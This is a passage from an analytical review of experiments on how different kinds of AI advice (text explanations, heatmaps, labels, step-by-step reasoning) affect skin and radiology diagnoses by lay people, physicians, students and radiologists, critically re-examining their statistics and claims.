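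Average confidence rose by 1.9 points with text and by the same amount with label-only advice, so a general rise in confidence does not explain the effect. Text seems to have shifted people's confidence toward wrong answers.

### People who followed the AI into both errors

Xu and colleagues call a participant "deferential" if they gave the wrong answer on both images that the AI got wrong. Before seeing any advice, deferential participants were right 65.8 per cent of the time and the others 72.5 per cent. Xu concludes in Zewe's article that the people who could benefit most from AI are often the ones it is most likely to mislead.

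Part of this result follows from the definition of deferential participants. Someone who ignores the AI and is right 65 per cent of the time has about a 12 per cent chance of getting both images wrong, compared with about 6 per cent for someone who is right 75 per cent of the time. Weak diagnosticians are therefore more likely to be classed as deferential even if they ignore the AI. Each person saw only two wrong predictions, which is too few to distinguish deference from weak diagnostic skill.

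Deferential participants also benefited more from the advice. In the statistical model, their accuracy rose by 9.3 points, compared with 3.8 for the others, which left the two groups with similar accuracy. Someone who is bad at judging moles does well to follow an AI that is right five times in six, even though they will also follow its errors. But they cannot tell from fluent text whether the AI is that accurate.

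People who reported more trust in AI systems were more likely to be deferential. People with experience of skin disease were also more likely to be deferential, by 13.5 points (p = 0.001). This is a little surprising, because one might expect them to rely more on their own judgement. Text advice produced the highest share of deferential participants, but its lead of 4 to 7 points over the other kinds of advice could be due to chance.

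### When the better average is the worse choice

The separate figures for right and wrong predictions make it possible to estimate how text and label-only advice would compare if the AI were better or worse. If it is right on a fraction $a$ of images, and the effects stay constant, the average changes in accuracy are

$$\text{text} = 13.4a - 21.1(1-a), \qquad \text{label only} = 8.6a - 14.6(1-a)$$

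| AI accuracy | Text | Label only |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −3.9 | −3.0 |
| 58% | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| 70% | +3.1 | +1.6 |
| 83.3% | +7.7 | +4.7 |
| 95% | +11.7 | +7.4 |

When the AI is right about 58 per cent of the time, people do equally well with either kind of advice, but slightly worse than with none. Text starts to help when the AI is right about 61 per cent of the time, and label-only advice at about 63. On average accuracy alone, text is therefore better whenever the AI is good enough to be worth consulting. Even at 76.9 per cent, the accuracy of Chanda and colleagues' second classifier at a new clinic, the gains would be 5.4 points for text and 3.2 for label-only advice.

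The effects would probably vary in practice. People who noticed frequent mistakes would presumably trust the AI less, and less skilled people would have more to gain by following it. The inputs are also uncertain, so the true crossing point could be well above or below 58 per cent.

A more serious problem is that average accuracy counts a missed melanoma and a needless visit to the doctor as one error each. If the AI got 1,000 of 1,200 photographs right, text would produce 48 more correct answers than label-only advice on those 1,000 and 13 fewer on the other 200, a net gain of 35.

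If those changes applied equally to melanomas and nevi, text would still be the better choice however the two kinds of error were weighted, because people would miss fewer melanomas and make fewer needless visits. That conclusion changes if the gains are mainly on nevi, and in this experiment the overall effect of AI advice was almost entirely on nevi.

If, for illustration, all 48 gained answers concerned nevi, and the 13 lost answers concerned 7 nevi and 6 melanomas, text would prevent a net 41 needless visits but cause 6 more missed melanomas. Text would then be the worse choice for anyone who considers one missed melanoma worse than about seven needless visits, as most people surely would. Xu and colleagues do not report the effect of text separately for melanomas and nevi, the comparison that a company choosing between the two displays would most need.

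A person with a false alarm goes to a doctor, who can correct it. Columbia DBMI's article describes this as extra work for the doctor, who must find out what is wrong and also talk the patient out of an answer they already believe. But a person who reads three plausible reasons why a melanoma is a harmless mole may not see a doctor, and then nobody corrects the mistake.

Half of the photographs in the experiment showed melanomas, whereas most moles that people photograph at home are harmless. If 10 moles in 1,000 are melanomas and the AI correctly classifies 85 per cent of both melanomas and harmless moles, it will raise about 150 false alarms and miss one or two melanomas. Most of the people misled by a fluent text would therefore worry needlessly, but most of the harm would fall on the few who were wrongly reassured.

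### Why reasons might persuade

Xu and colleagues suggest several reasons why text is persuasive, but their experiment did not test any of them. It compared whole formats, which differ in many ways.

The simplest explanation, which can only be partial, is that text is easy to use. A written reason takes less work than a heatmap or a set of similar images, and people may mistake ease of reading for a sign that the content is true. But label-only advice, which is just one word and a number, was the easiest to read and persuaded people least. Similar images take the most work to use, yet they persuaded people at least as much as heatmaps did.

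The research that Xu and colleagues cite in support does not fit this idea well either. In *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?* (2024), Carrasco-Farré found that arguments written by language models were as persuasive as those written by people, even though their more complex grammar and vocabulary took more effort to read.

A second explanation is that a label gives only the diagnosis, while text also gives reasons that connect it to the photograph, so the account seems complete. The reader can say why the mole is a melanoma and may take this for understanding. If so, the presence of reasons should matter more than their content, which would explain why poor texts worked about as well as good ones.

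Evidence from outside medicine fits this. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Ding and colleagues (2025) in which adding citations to a chatbot's answers raised people's trust even when the citations were random. It also cites a finding that fewer than 1 per cent of people who see one of Google's AI summaries click through to a source, so few would discover that a source didn't support the summary.

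The third explanation is that text directs the reader's attention. When a text mentions an irregular border, the reader looks at the border, and most borders look irregular to someone looking for irregularity. The reader then feels that they have confirmed the claim, although they have only confirmed that the feature is present to some degree. Heatmaps also direct attention, but they don't specify which feature to look for. This explanation fits the texts in the experiment particularly well, because GPT-4V seldom invented signs and often cited ones that were only partly present.

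The tutorial may have strengthened the effect, because GPT-4V's texts followed the ABCDE rule that participants had just learned to regard as correct. People who had never heard of the rule might find "the shape of one half does not match the other half" less impressive, or they might be even less able to question it. The experiment can't show which, because every group received the tutorial. A more direct test of the attention explanation would compare texts that name particular features with texts of equal length that don't.

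The length of an explanation may also make it more convincing. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge how likely a language model's answers to general questions were to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its standard explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, apparently because they took length as a sign of competence, but the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

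This is good evidence that length can mislead, but length probably explains little of the mole results, because the prompt told GPT-4V to be as short as possible and to write only bullet points. If a few short bullets can shift people's diagnoses, the long, well-organised answers that chatbots usually give might shift them further. This would be easy to test by giving different readers short and long texts for the same mole.

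Lack and colleagues propose a different explanation, based on other people's experiments rather than a new one of their own. They focus mainly on chains of thought, which resemble a person working through a problem and so encourage readers to see the system as something that thinks. That is not enough to make readers defer to it, because people think too, and nobody would let just anyone calculate a drug dose. Readers must also believe that the system knows more than they do. They get this belief from computers' reputation for precision and from years of headlines about AI outperforming doctors.

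They connect this with a philosophical view of authority, in which an expert's judgement replaces one's own weighing of the evidence instead of being added to it. Patients often have good reason to treat a doctor this way. To have good reason to treat a chatbot the same way, they would need evidence of how often it is right, which readers of a fluent text seldom have. Lack and colleagues mention a study in which some participants saw an explanation that contradicted known medical facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

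They also contrast chatbots with ordinary machines. If a washing machine always finishes later than predicted, its owner soon learns to discount the prediction, having compared it with the result every week. Someone who photographs a worrying mole gets one answer and may wait weeks for a biopsy result, or never get one. Without repeated feedback, they may have only the quality of the writing to judge the answer by.

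This account only partly explains the mole experiment. All four groups knew that their advice came from an AI, so the AI's reputation can explain why a label alone swayed people, but not why text swayed them more. On this account, the extra effect of text would have to come from the impression of a thinking agent, and a short list of bullet points about asymmetry and colour gives less of that impression than a chain of thought does. The story and attention explanations fit the details better, although neither has been tested directly on medical images.

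Xu's summary in the Columbia DBMI article is compatible with all of these. Xu says that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while for a less experienced user "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence". But GPT-4V's text only made the case for the classifier's diagnosis, so a reader who took it as separate evidence was counting the same diagnosis twice.

### When people have to find the answer themselves

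Participants in the mole experiment chose between two options with an AI verdict on the screen, but people with a real skin problem usually have to work out what to ask and which of several answers applies to them.

A trial led by Rory Sayres, an AI health researcher at Google, came closer to that situation. *An AI-powered dermatology program led to more confident, accurate diagnoses* (Lutton, 2026) reports that 2,345 people saw photographs from 127 patients and imagined the skin problems were their own. One group could search the web as usual. A second used a prototype app that suggested conditions. A third used the same app, but its suggestions secretly came from panels of dermatologists.

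Participants named the right condition 7.9 per cent of the time with web searches, 22.8 per cent with the AI and 36.2 per cent with the dermatologists' answers. The share who felt confident that they could name the condition was 41.2 per cent with web searches and 62.3 per cent with the AI. Compared with web searches, the AI therefore raised accuracy by 15 percentage points and confidence by 21. With either method, most of the people who felt confident must have been wrong.

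Knowing what to do next matters more to a patient than knowing the name of the condition, but the benefit for choosing the next step was small. Google Research's *Research into how AI can help users understand skin conditions* reports "some benefits" for this choice. According to Practical Dermatology's *AI Dermatology Tools Improve Patient Diagnostic Accuracy in Survey Study*, only the dermatologists' answers produced a significant improvement, from 60.10 to 62.95 per cent. Better answers from the AI would probably not have changed much, since the dermatologists' answers added less than three percentage points.

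Participants in the trial who had specialists' suggestions still did not name the right condition nearly two thirds of the time, which shows that people can fail to use good information. The trial measured the value of the suggestions but did not compare written reasons with a bare list of conditions.

A University of Oxford trial found the same problem in conversation. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios. Participants had to identify conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any source they liked.

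When the models received the scenarios directly, they identified a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 per cent. People who used the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2 per cent, no better than the control group. Some people left out important symptoms, and others received a correct suggestion but did not use it.

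The Oxford trial used no images, and nobody received a finished diagnosis with reasons attached, so it provides little direct evidence about image explanations. It does show that fluent text does not make people follow a language model in every setting, which limits what one can conclude from the mole experiment. There, the diagnosis was easy to follow because the screen showed only one and every reason supported it. In a conversation, the model may offer several possibilities, each with plausible reasons, and the user has to choose. A chatbot that received a photograph of a mole and replied with one firm diagnosis would resemble the mole experiment more than the Oxford trial.

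People also behave differently when the skin is their own. Google Research describes a separate study of people who used such tools for their own skin concerns, which compared the understanding they gained with what they gained from talking to a doctor. Such people have fears and hopes that a paid volunteer does not, which might make them more careful or more willing to accept a comforting answer. They may also know that their mole has doubled in size since the spring, which is one of the more important warning signs. GPT-4V and the participants judged strangers' moles from single photographs and could not have known of such a change, so the experiment could not show whether a fluent text about shape and colour would lead a mole's owner to disregard it.

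## How primary care physicians and medical students respond

Unlike lay people, physicians have medical training they can use to check GPT-4V's reasons. Zewe reports that clinicians "caught AI errors" that non-experts accepted. That claim comes from the second experiment by Xu and colleagues, which had 153 primary care physicians and a comparison group of 320 medical students. The physicians' accuracy hardly changed when the AI was wrong, but it was already so low that it could not have fallen much.

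### Three diagnoses for each photograph

Xu and colleagues recruited the physicians between June and September 2024 through Boston Medical Center, Stanford University and several online platforms for medical professionals. On average, the physicians were 34 years old and had practised for six years. The statistical tables include an estimate for physicians under 18, so at least one participant either entered the wrong age or was not a physician.

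Each participant saw 12 photographs with no patient history and typed up to three diagnoses for each, most likely first. The text box suggested names from a list of 445 skin diseases. Ten photographs showed one of four conditions: atopic dermatitis (a common form of eczema), pityriasis rosea (a rash that usually clears up without treatment), Lyme disease or cutaneous T-cell lymphoma. The other two showed conditions from a pool of 30 common ones. The AI correctly diagnosed an average of 9.5 of the 12 photographs, or 79.2 per cent.

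The kinds of advice and the two orders of work were the same as in the lay experiment. Two team members with medical expertise marked the typed answers. Participants also indicated whether they would refer the patient to a dermatologist, order a biopsy or do both, but the preprint analyses only their diagnoses and confidence. The omission is unfortunate because a physician who mistakes a lymphoma for eczema but orders a biopsy does the patient much less harm than one who only prescribes a cream.

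### How much the advice helped

Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5 per cent of the time, and one of their three diagnoses was right 16.1 per cent of the time. These figures are low, but naming a rash from one photograph is much harder than choosing between melanoma and nevus. In a clinic, a physician could also ask how long the rash had been there and whether the patient had been bitten by a tick.

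With AI, first-diagnosis accuracy rose by 21.5 percentage points to about 33 per cent, and three-diagnosis accuracy by 43.5 points to about 60 per cent. The improvement in first diagnoses was significant for all four main conditions. Nahm, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology*, also cite a gain of 16.5 per cent across 128 skin conditions when other health professionals who were not dermatologists used PanDerm, a specialist model.

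The gains were large, but a physician who simply copied the AI's diagnosis would have been right 79.2 per cent of the time. If accuracy changed only on images that the AI got right, the overall gain of 21.5 points means a gain of about 27 points on those images. On that assumption, when the AI was right and the physicians' own first choice was wrong, they put the AI's diagnosis first only about 31 per cent of the time. When the AI was right and its diagnosis was missing from their list, they added it about 65 per cent of the time. Many seem to have treated the AI's answer as a possibility worth mentioning but not as the best one.

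The gains for each kind of advice, in percentage points, were:

| Advice | First diagnosis right | Right diagnosis among the three |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | +25.8 | +45.0 |
| Heatmap | +21.6 | +48.8 |
| Similar images | +21.0 | +43.8 |
| Text | +17.7 | +36.9 |

Text, which had helped lay people most, helped physicians least on both measures. But the 8.1-point difference between text and label-only advice on first diagnoses could easily be due to chance. Xu and colleagues give p = 0.268 in their main text and p = 0.205 in a supplementary table. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 20.7 points worse with text to 4.4 points better, which fits the second p-value. The statement in Zewe's article that clinicians performed best with only a prediction is therefore too strong. Gains in three-diagnosis accuracy were slightly larger with heatmaps.

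The supplementary table also suggests that most of the apparent disadvantage of text comes from the label-only group's lower starting point. Before they saw any advice, the physicians who would later read text were 7.0 points more accurate than those who would see only a label, after adjustment for age, experience and other factors. Participants had been assigned at random, so this gap was presumably due to chance (p = 0.251). After the advice, the text group was only 1.1 points behind, so physicians in the two groups ended up about equally accurate.

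Results also varied by disease. For atopic dermatitis, the gain was 17.4 points smaller with text than with a label alone (p = 0.054), while for cutaneous T-cell lymphoma it was 1.9 points larger. Uneven differences like these are common when small groups are divided further. Only physicians who worked human-first gave an unaided answer, so the gain for each kind of advice was probably measured in just 20 to 25 physicians.

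Xu and colleagues also compared explanations that the three dermatologists had rated highly. When the AI was right, the gain was 60 points smaller with a highly rated text than with a highly rated heatmap (p < 0.001). That difference is hard to believe, because the overall gains differ by only about four points. Perhaps physicians saw very few highly rated heatmaps. The result is also doubtful because the supplement's commentary describes highly rated heatmaps as significantly worse than similar images, while the table shows them 55 points better.

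### Confidence and calibration

Text raised the physicians' confidence by 3.5 points and heatmaps raised it by 2.8, both significant increases. Label-only advice raised it by 1.8 points, which was not significant. Text produced the largest rise in confidence and the smallest rise in accuracy, but the formats did not differ significantly on either measure.

Xu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that text improved calibration. Physicians' confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy without AI (r = 0.084), but the correlation was significantly higher with text (r = 0.494, p = 0.018). More confident physicians then tended to be more accurate, which would help a colleague or patient decide how seriously to take their opinion. As in the lay experiment, though, a correlation alone does not establish good calibration.

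The improvement was also measured in a small group. The reported correlation of 0.494 (p = 0.010) implies about 26 physicians, so a few individuals can change the correlation considerably.

When the AI was wrong, the correlation was significantly better with text than with other kinds of advice (p = 0.010), the opposite of the result for lay people. But the 26 physicians would have seen only about 65 wrong predictions between them. If they were right on 11.5 per cent of those images, the correlation depends on seven or eight right answers. The same comparison for three-diagnosis accuracy was not quite significant (p = 0.059).

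Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians are wary of language models and therefore think harder when they read a model's explanation. This is plausible, and thinking harder would be a benefit even if the explanation did not improve accuracy. The experiment did not measure how hard the physicians thought, so a larger study would need to confirm both the effect and its cause.

### Why accuracy can hide deference

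On images that the AI got wrong, the physicians' accuracy changed by no more than 2.1 points with any kind of advice, and none of the changes was significant. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that physicians relied on their own expertise instead of following the AI's errors. They do not consider whether the physicians' accuracy could have fallen much further.

Following a wrong AI diagnosis lowers a physician's accuracy only if the physician's first diagnosis was right. Suppose a photograph shows Lyme disease. A physician first thinks it is psoriasis, then switches to pityriasis rosea after reading the AI's wrong diagnosis. The physician has followed the AI into an error, but the accuracy score does not change because both diagnoses were wrong.

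If the physicians' unaided accuracy on these images was close to their overall 11.5 per cent, following the AI every time would have lowered it by only about 11.5 points. A score that starts near its minimum can't fall far, which researchers call a floor effect. Lay people started at about 70 per cent, so their accuracy could have fallen by about 70 points.

The physicians' use of correct advice gives an idea of how much deference the floor might hide. They put the AI's diagnosis first in about 31 per cent of the cases where it was right and they had been wrong. If they had been equally ready to accept it when it was wrong, they would have followed the AI into an error on about 31 of every 100 such images:

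| On 100 images that the AI got wrong | Right at first | Wrong at first |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' first answers | 11.5 | 88.5 |
| Switch to the AI's wrong diagnosis | 3.5 | 27.5 |
| Effect on accuracy | −3.5 points | None |

Accuracy would fall by about 3.5 points, and most of the deference would not show up. The experiment could hardly distinguish a fall that small from no change. For example, its estimate of the difference between text and label-only advice on these images has a margin of error of about 12 points.

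The finding that physicians resist bad advice also depends on what happened to a very small number of initially right answers. Between 75 and 100 physicians probably worked human-first, and each saw about 2.5 wrong predictions. With 11.5 per cent of their initial answers right on those images, they would have started with only 20 to 30 right answers across all four kinds of advice.

A direct measure would be how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis, either as their first choice or anywhere in their list. The preprint's text and tables do not report this, although it should be easy to calculate from the typed answers. Xu and colleagues include a figure of cases in which people followed the AI when it was wrong, and some of those people were physicians, so it happened at least sometimes. Chanda and colleagues did report how often clinicians agreed with wrong diagnoses in their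 first melanoma experiment.

The supplement's commentary presents a coefficient of −34.9 points as confirmation that physicians' performance drops when the AI is wrong. That claim contradicts the main text. For label-only advice, the coefficient compares the change in performance on images the AI got wrong with the change on images it got right. Physicians gained a lot from correct advice and nothing from wrong advice, which alone would produce a large negative coefficient.

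In Zewe's article, Xu says that a clinician "already has a diagnosis in mind" and catches a bad explanation by checking the AI against that diagnosis. The low starting accuracy also makes this hard to accept, because the clinician's initial diagnosis in this experiment was wrong nearly nine times in ten. A physician who rejects the AI's wrong answer in favour of a different wrong answer has resisted the AI, but not in a way that helps the patient.

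### What "deferential" means on a hard task

Xu and colleagues also compared how many participants in each group were deferential, meaning they were right only when the AI was right. In the lay experiment, some weak diagnosticians were also counted as deferential under this definition, and the problem is much bigger here.

A physician who ignored the AI and had an 11.5 per cent chance of being right about any given photograph would have about a 74 per cent chance of being wrong on every image that the AI got wrong. Roughly three quarters of such physicians would therefore count as deferential even though they had ignored the AI. The corresponding figure for a weak lay diagnostician was about 12 per cent.

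This also affects the finding that deferential physicians were 19.4 points less accurate than the others before they saw any advice. A physician needed only one right answer on an image that the AI got wrong to be classed as non-deferential. When right answers are so rare, that rule mostly separates the more skilled physicians from the less skilled.

Deferential physicians also scored lower on critical thinking, and Xu and colleagues suggest this might explain their lower initial accuracy. The test was three short arithmetic puzzles with tempting wrong answers, such as how long 50 printers need to print 50 pages. People who pause over such puzzles may well also pause over an AI's diagnosis, but they may equally be better diagnosticians. The definition of deference doesn't separate these two possibilities.

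According to the paper's main text, the share of deferential physicians was lowest with text explanations, whereas the share among lay people had been highest with them. After adjustment for other factors, however, the share of deferential physicians was 5.3 points lower with heatmaps than with text explanations. None of these differences was significant.

### What the medical students add

The lay people and the physicians did such different tasks that the difference in their behaviour cannot be attributed to expertise. Xu and colleagues therefore recruited the 320 medical students, who diagnosed the same skin conditions as the physicians with the same kinds of advice, so a difference between these two groups could not come from the task alone.

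The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. A clear drop in the students' accuracy on images that the AI got wrong would be a good answer to the floor objection. Students presumably start with no more right answers than physicians do, so such a drop would show that the task leaves enough room to detect deference. But the preprint shows the students' accuracy only in charts, without the estimates and confidence intervals that it gives for physicians.

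The paper reports that the share of deferential participants was 6.7 points lower among physicians than among students (p = 0.037) after adjustment for experience, knowledge of skin disease and other factors. The definition of deference could account for a difference this small. If both groups had ignored the AI, and students had been right 8.3 per cent of the time instead of 11.5, the definition alone would have produced a gap of about that size. The comparison rules out task difficulty as the reason for the difference, but it does not separate deference from lack of skill.

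Participants who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about skin disease were also 7.3 points less likely to be deferential (p = 0.005). This result is equally consistent with expertise protecting people from bad advice and with more knowledgeable people getting more answers right.

Columbia DBMI claims that resilience "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience". Experience may well help, but the figures in the supplement don't show a steady increase in resilience. Compared with participants who had one to three years of medical experience, the deferential share was 4.0 points lower for those with 5 to 10 years, 16.4 points lower for those with 10 to 20 years, and 3.1 points lower for those with more than 20. Only the difference for the 10-to-20-year group is significant.

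The same article acknowledges that physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its advice first, particularly when the advice came with text. This suggests that physicians can't reliably recognise a bad explanation.

### When clinicians have more to lose

Xu and colleagues cite other research in which AI misled medical experts outside dermatology. They also compare their results with an experiment by Groh and colleagues on how physicians diagnose skin disease. In that experiment, the gap in physicians' accuracy between light and dark skin narrowed when the AI was right 84 per cent of the time and widened when it was right only 47 per cent of the time. The gap similarly narrowed in Xu and colleagues' own study, from 4.6 to 2.9 points, though that change could be due to chance. They infer that physicians may adopt more of the AI's mistakes as it becomes less accurate, especially on harder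 cases such as images of dark skin. This inference fits poorly with their conclusion that physicians are resilient.

A fairer test would use a task that physicians often get right without help, and dermatology has such tasks. *From algorithm performance to clinical value in AI-assisted skin cancer diagnostics*, a review, describes a randomised trial in which physicians without specialist expertise were right 43.8 per cent of the time unaided and 53.9 per cent with AI. Trainees from outside dermatology gained most, improving from 30.7 to 54.7 per cent. The physicians' unaided accuracy of 43.8 per cent was almost four times that in the experiment by Xu and colleagues, so they had more accuracy to lose. However, the review gives only averages, which can conceal large losses on the cases that the AI gets wrong.

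*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., *JAMA*, 2023) compared the effects of good and bad AI advice. The researchers gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was responsible. Some AI predictions came from a standard model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps.

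| Advice | Accuracy without heatmap | Accuracy with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | – |
| Standard AI | 75.9% | 77.5% |
| Biased AI | 61.7% | 64.0% |

Biased predictions cut the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. With heatmaps, the loss was 9.1 points, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The heatmaps could show that a biased model was responding to parts of the X-ray unrelated to the disease, so they should have helped more if clinicians could use them to spot a bad model.

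These clinicians started with about the same accuracy as the lay people in the mole experiment (73.0 per cent and 69.7 per cent). Lay people lost 14.6 points when a label without reasons was wrong, and the clinicians lost 11.3. The tasks and the kinds of error were too different for an exact comparison, but a rough one suggests that clinical training offers less protection than the results from primary care physicians imply. It also makes the floor effect a more likely explanation for those results.

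*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, warns that clinicians may change their decisions for the worse when an AI seems authoritative, but may also do worse by ignoring good advice. The primary care physicians often ignored good advice. They put the right diagnosis first about a third of the time, although the AI they were using was right nearly four times in five. GPT-4V's bullet points did not help them recognise when the AI was right. An explanation that did so would have helped their patients more than one that merely avoided misleading the physicians.

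## How radiologists and other image readers respond to different kinds of explanation

The primary care physicians were so rarely right on their own that wrong advice could hardly lower their accuracy. Radiologists read medical images for a living, so researchers can give them cases they often diagnose correctly unaided and test how wrong advice affects their accuracy.

The most favourable result for written explanations comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), which found that radiologists were right 12.2 percentage points more often with step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4 than with no AI. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists catch GPT-4's mistakes, but their figures give little support for this.

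### Three ways of asking for a diagnosis

Spitzer and colleagues recruited 101 US radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience, through a market research firm. Each diagnosed the same 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, a series of picture quizzes for doctors. Every case had one or two CT or MRI images and a description of about 55 words. The radiologists typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list.

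The researchers randomly assigned 24 radiologists to work without AI and the rest to receive one of three kinds of advice. GPT-4 made the diagnoses from the images and the description and also wrote the explanations, and the researchers left its errors in. The three kinds of advice differed only in the prompt used to produce them. "Diagnose the patient" produced a short answer (24 radiologists). A request to list and explain diagnoses produced five ranked possibilities with a brief justification for each (30 radiologists). A request to "explain step-by-step" produced a chain of reasoning that ended in one diagnosis (23 radiologists).

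Spitzer and colleagues describe the short answer as a diagnosis without explanation, but it averaged 63 words, and the example they print gives reasons. The patient is a 59-year-old woman with a painful eye that had been blind for years, a mass in the eye socket, masses in her liver, enlarged lymph nodes and abnormal bone in her spine. The short answer gives these findings as reasons for diagnosing metastatic cancer, possibly from a melanoma of the eye. Unlike the label-only advice in the dermatology experiments, it is itself an explanation, so the study compares a short explanation with a long one (189 words on average) and a list (209 words).

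The step-by-step answer in the example correctly diagnoses a melanoma of the eye that has spread. But nearly every step restates the written description, so a radiologist could follow the argument without looking at the scan. The step headed "Pathological Confirmation" cites the removal of the eye to relieve symptoms and obtain tissue, but it doesn't confirm the diagnosis because the description gives no result from that tissue. The list starts with metastatic carcinoma and never mentions melanoma.

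### What the radiologists gained

| Comparison | Difference in accuracy (points) | 95% confidence interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer against no AI | +5.0 | −1.8 to 11.8 | 0.150 |
| List against no AI | +2.5 | −4.0 to 9.0 | 0.446 |
| Step-by-step against no AI | +12.2 | 5.3 to 19.2 | 0.001 |
| Step-by-step against short answer | +7.2 | 0.3 to 14.2 | 0.040 |
| Step-by-step against list | +9.7 | 3.2 to 16.3 | 0.004 |

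Only step-by-step reasoning clearly improved the radiologists' diagnoses compared with working alone. The gain was about the same, at 13.0 points, when specialists judged cases from their own field. The radiologists rated all three kinds of advice about equally helpful, so their ratings did not show which one improved their diagnoses.

The prompt also changed how often GPT-4 was right. Its diagnosis was correct in 15 of the 20 cases when it gave a short answer and in 16 when it gave step-by-step reasoning. When it listed several diagnoses, the first was correct in 13 cases, and the list included the correct one in 16. Radiologists who read the reasoning therefore had correct advice on one more case than those who read the short answers, which could raise their accuracy by up to five percentage points.

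Spitzer and colleagues deliberately let the diagnosis vary along with the explanation, because changing the prompt in practice changes both. This design is sensible for deciding how to prompt GPT-4, but it makes it harder to tell whether radiologists benefited from reading the reasoning or from getting a better diagnosis.

### Whether the reasoning exposed errors

A press release, LMU Munich's *Medical diagnoses* (2026), repeats the claim that step-by-step explanations made radiologists more likely to recognise errors. It adds that short answers and lists without elaboration "can foster misplaced confidence". The experiment offers a direct check, because the researchers recorded how often a radiologist's diagnosis matched GPT-4's:

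| GPT-4's output | Short answer | List (first diagnosis) | Step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and explanation right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Diagnosis and explanation wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasoning (30.4 per cent) as with the short answer, so seeing the steps does not seem to have helped them spot mistakes. The reasoning did much better than the list, but so did the short answer, which contradicts the press release's warning about short answers.

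The second row also fits the theory poorly. Radiologists who were checking the steps should have become more doubtful when a step was wrong. When the explanation for a correct diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis less often with the short answer and the list, but slightly more often with step-by-step reasoning. This doesn't prove that nobody checked, because the cases differed between columns and a good radiologist may rightly ignore a faulty step when the diagnosis is correct. Spitzer and colleagues observe that the correctness of the explanation had limited impact on whether radiologists followed the advice.

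The published percentages also show roughly where the 7.2-point advantage over the short answer came from. They fit only one division of the cases between right and wrong explanations, which makes it possible to combine the first two rows:

| | Short answer | Step-by-step |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with a right diagnosis from GPT-4 | 15 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| How often radiologists followed it | 88.9% | 92.4% |
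| Resulting right answers, as a share of all answers | 66.7% | 73.9% |

The 7.2-point difference in the bottom row accounts for the step-by-step group's whole advantage. About 4.5 points come from GPT-4 being right on one more case in that group, and about 2.7 from radiologists following correct advice slightly more often. Correct answers given despite wrong advice added about the same amount to both groups' totals. The step-by-step group had one fewer case of wrong advice, so its success rate on such cases may have been slightly higher, but the two groups did not receive wrong advice on all the same cases.

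The reasoning can still be useful. If GPT-4 gives better diagnoses when it reasons at length, and radiologists accept the right ones more readily, then patients benefit, whatever the mechanism. The reasoning also did no visible harm when GPT-4 was wrong, unlike the text that lay people read about moles. But only four of the step-by-step diagnoses were wrong, so the 23 radiologists made only 92 judgements of wrong diagnoses, too few to rule out a ten-point difference from the short answer in either direction.

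### Cases where every format gave the same quality of advice

Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the format from the quality of the advice by keeping only cases where the diagnosis and explanation were right in all three formats, or wrong in all three. The percentages imply that eight of the 20 cases remained. On these, radiologists were right 77.6 per cent of the time without AI, 89.6 per cent with the short answer, 94.0 per cent with step-by-step reasoning and 95.8 per cent with the list. (The paper gives two figures for the short answer, but one duplicates the figure for radiologists without AI and is presumably a slip.)

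In this subset, step-by-step reasoning no longer had an advantage, and the list, the worst of the three formats overall, did slightly better than the others. Radiologists who read lists usually followed GPT-4's advice even when it was wrong, so their score of 95.8 per cent suggests that GPT-4 was right in all eight cases. If so, the subset shows that the format hardly matters when the advice is good, but it can't show whether reasoning helps radiologists to catch errors, because it contained no errors.

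Spitzer and colleagues reply that this restriction excludes the cases in which the AI's support made the most difference. That is true, but in those cases the quality of the advice also differed between formats, so a difference in results can't be attributed to format alone.

Their stronger reply is a regression on all the cases, adjusted for whether the diagnosis and the explanation were right. The odds of a correct answer were still about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step reasoning as with the short answer (p = 0.016), and about 2.8 times as high as with the list (p < 0.001). If the adjustment works, better advice can't fully explain the difference.

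The regression result calls for caution because adjusting for whether the advice was right is not the same as adjusting for how difficult the case was, and the formats gave wrong advice on different cases. The regression also adjusts for errors in the explanation, and longer explanations seem to have contained more of them. Judging by the percentages, 8 of the 16 right diagnoses in the step-by-step format came with a wrong explanation, against 2 of 15 for the short answer. The adjusted result therefore estimates how well the step-by-step format would do if GPT-4 made fewer mistakes than it did. Even a perfect adjustment would show that the format helped, but not that it did so by exposing errors.

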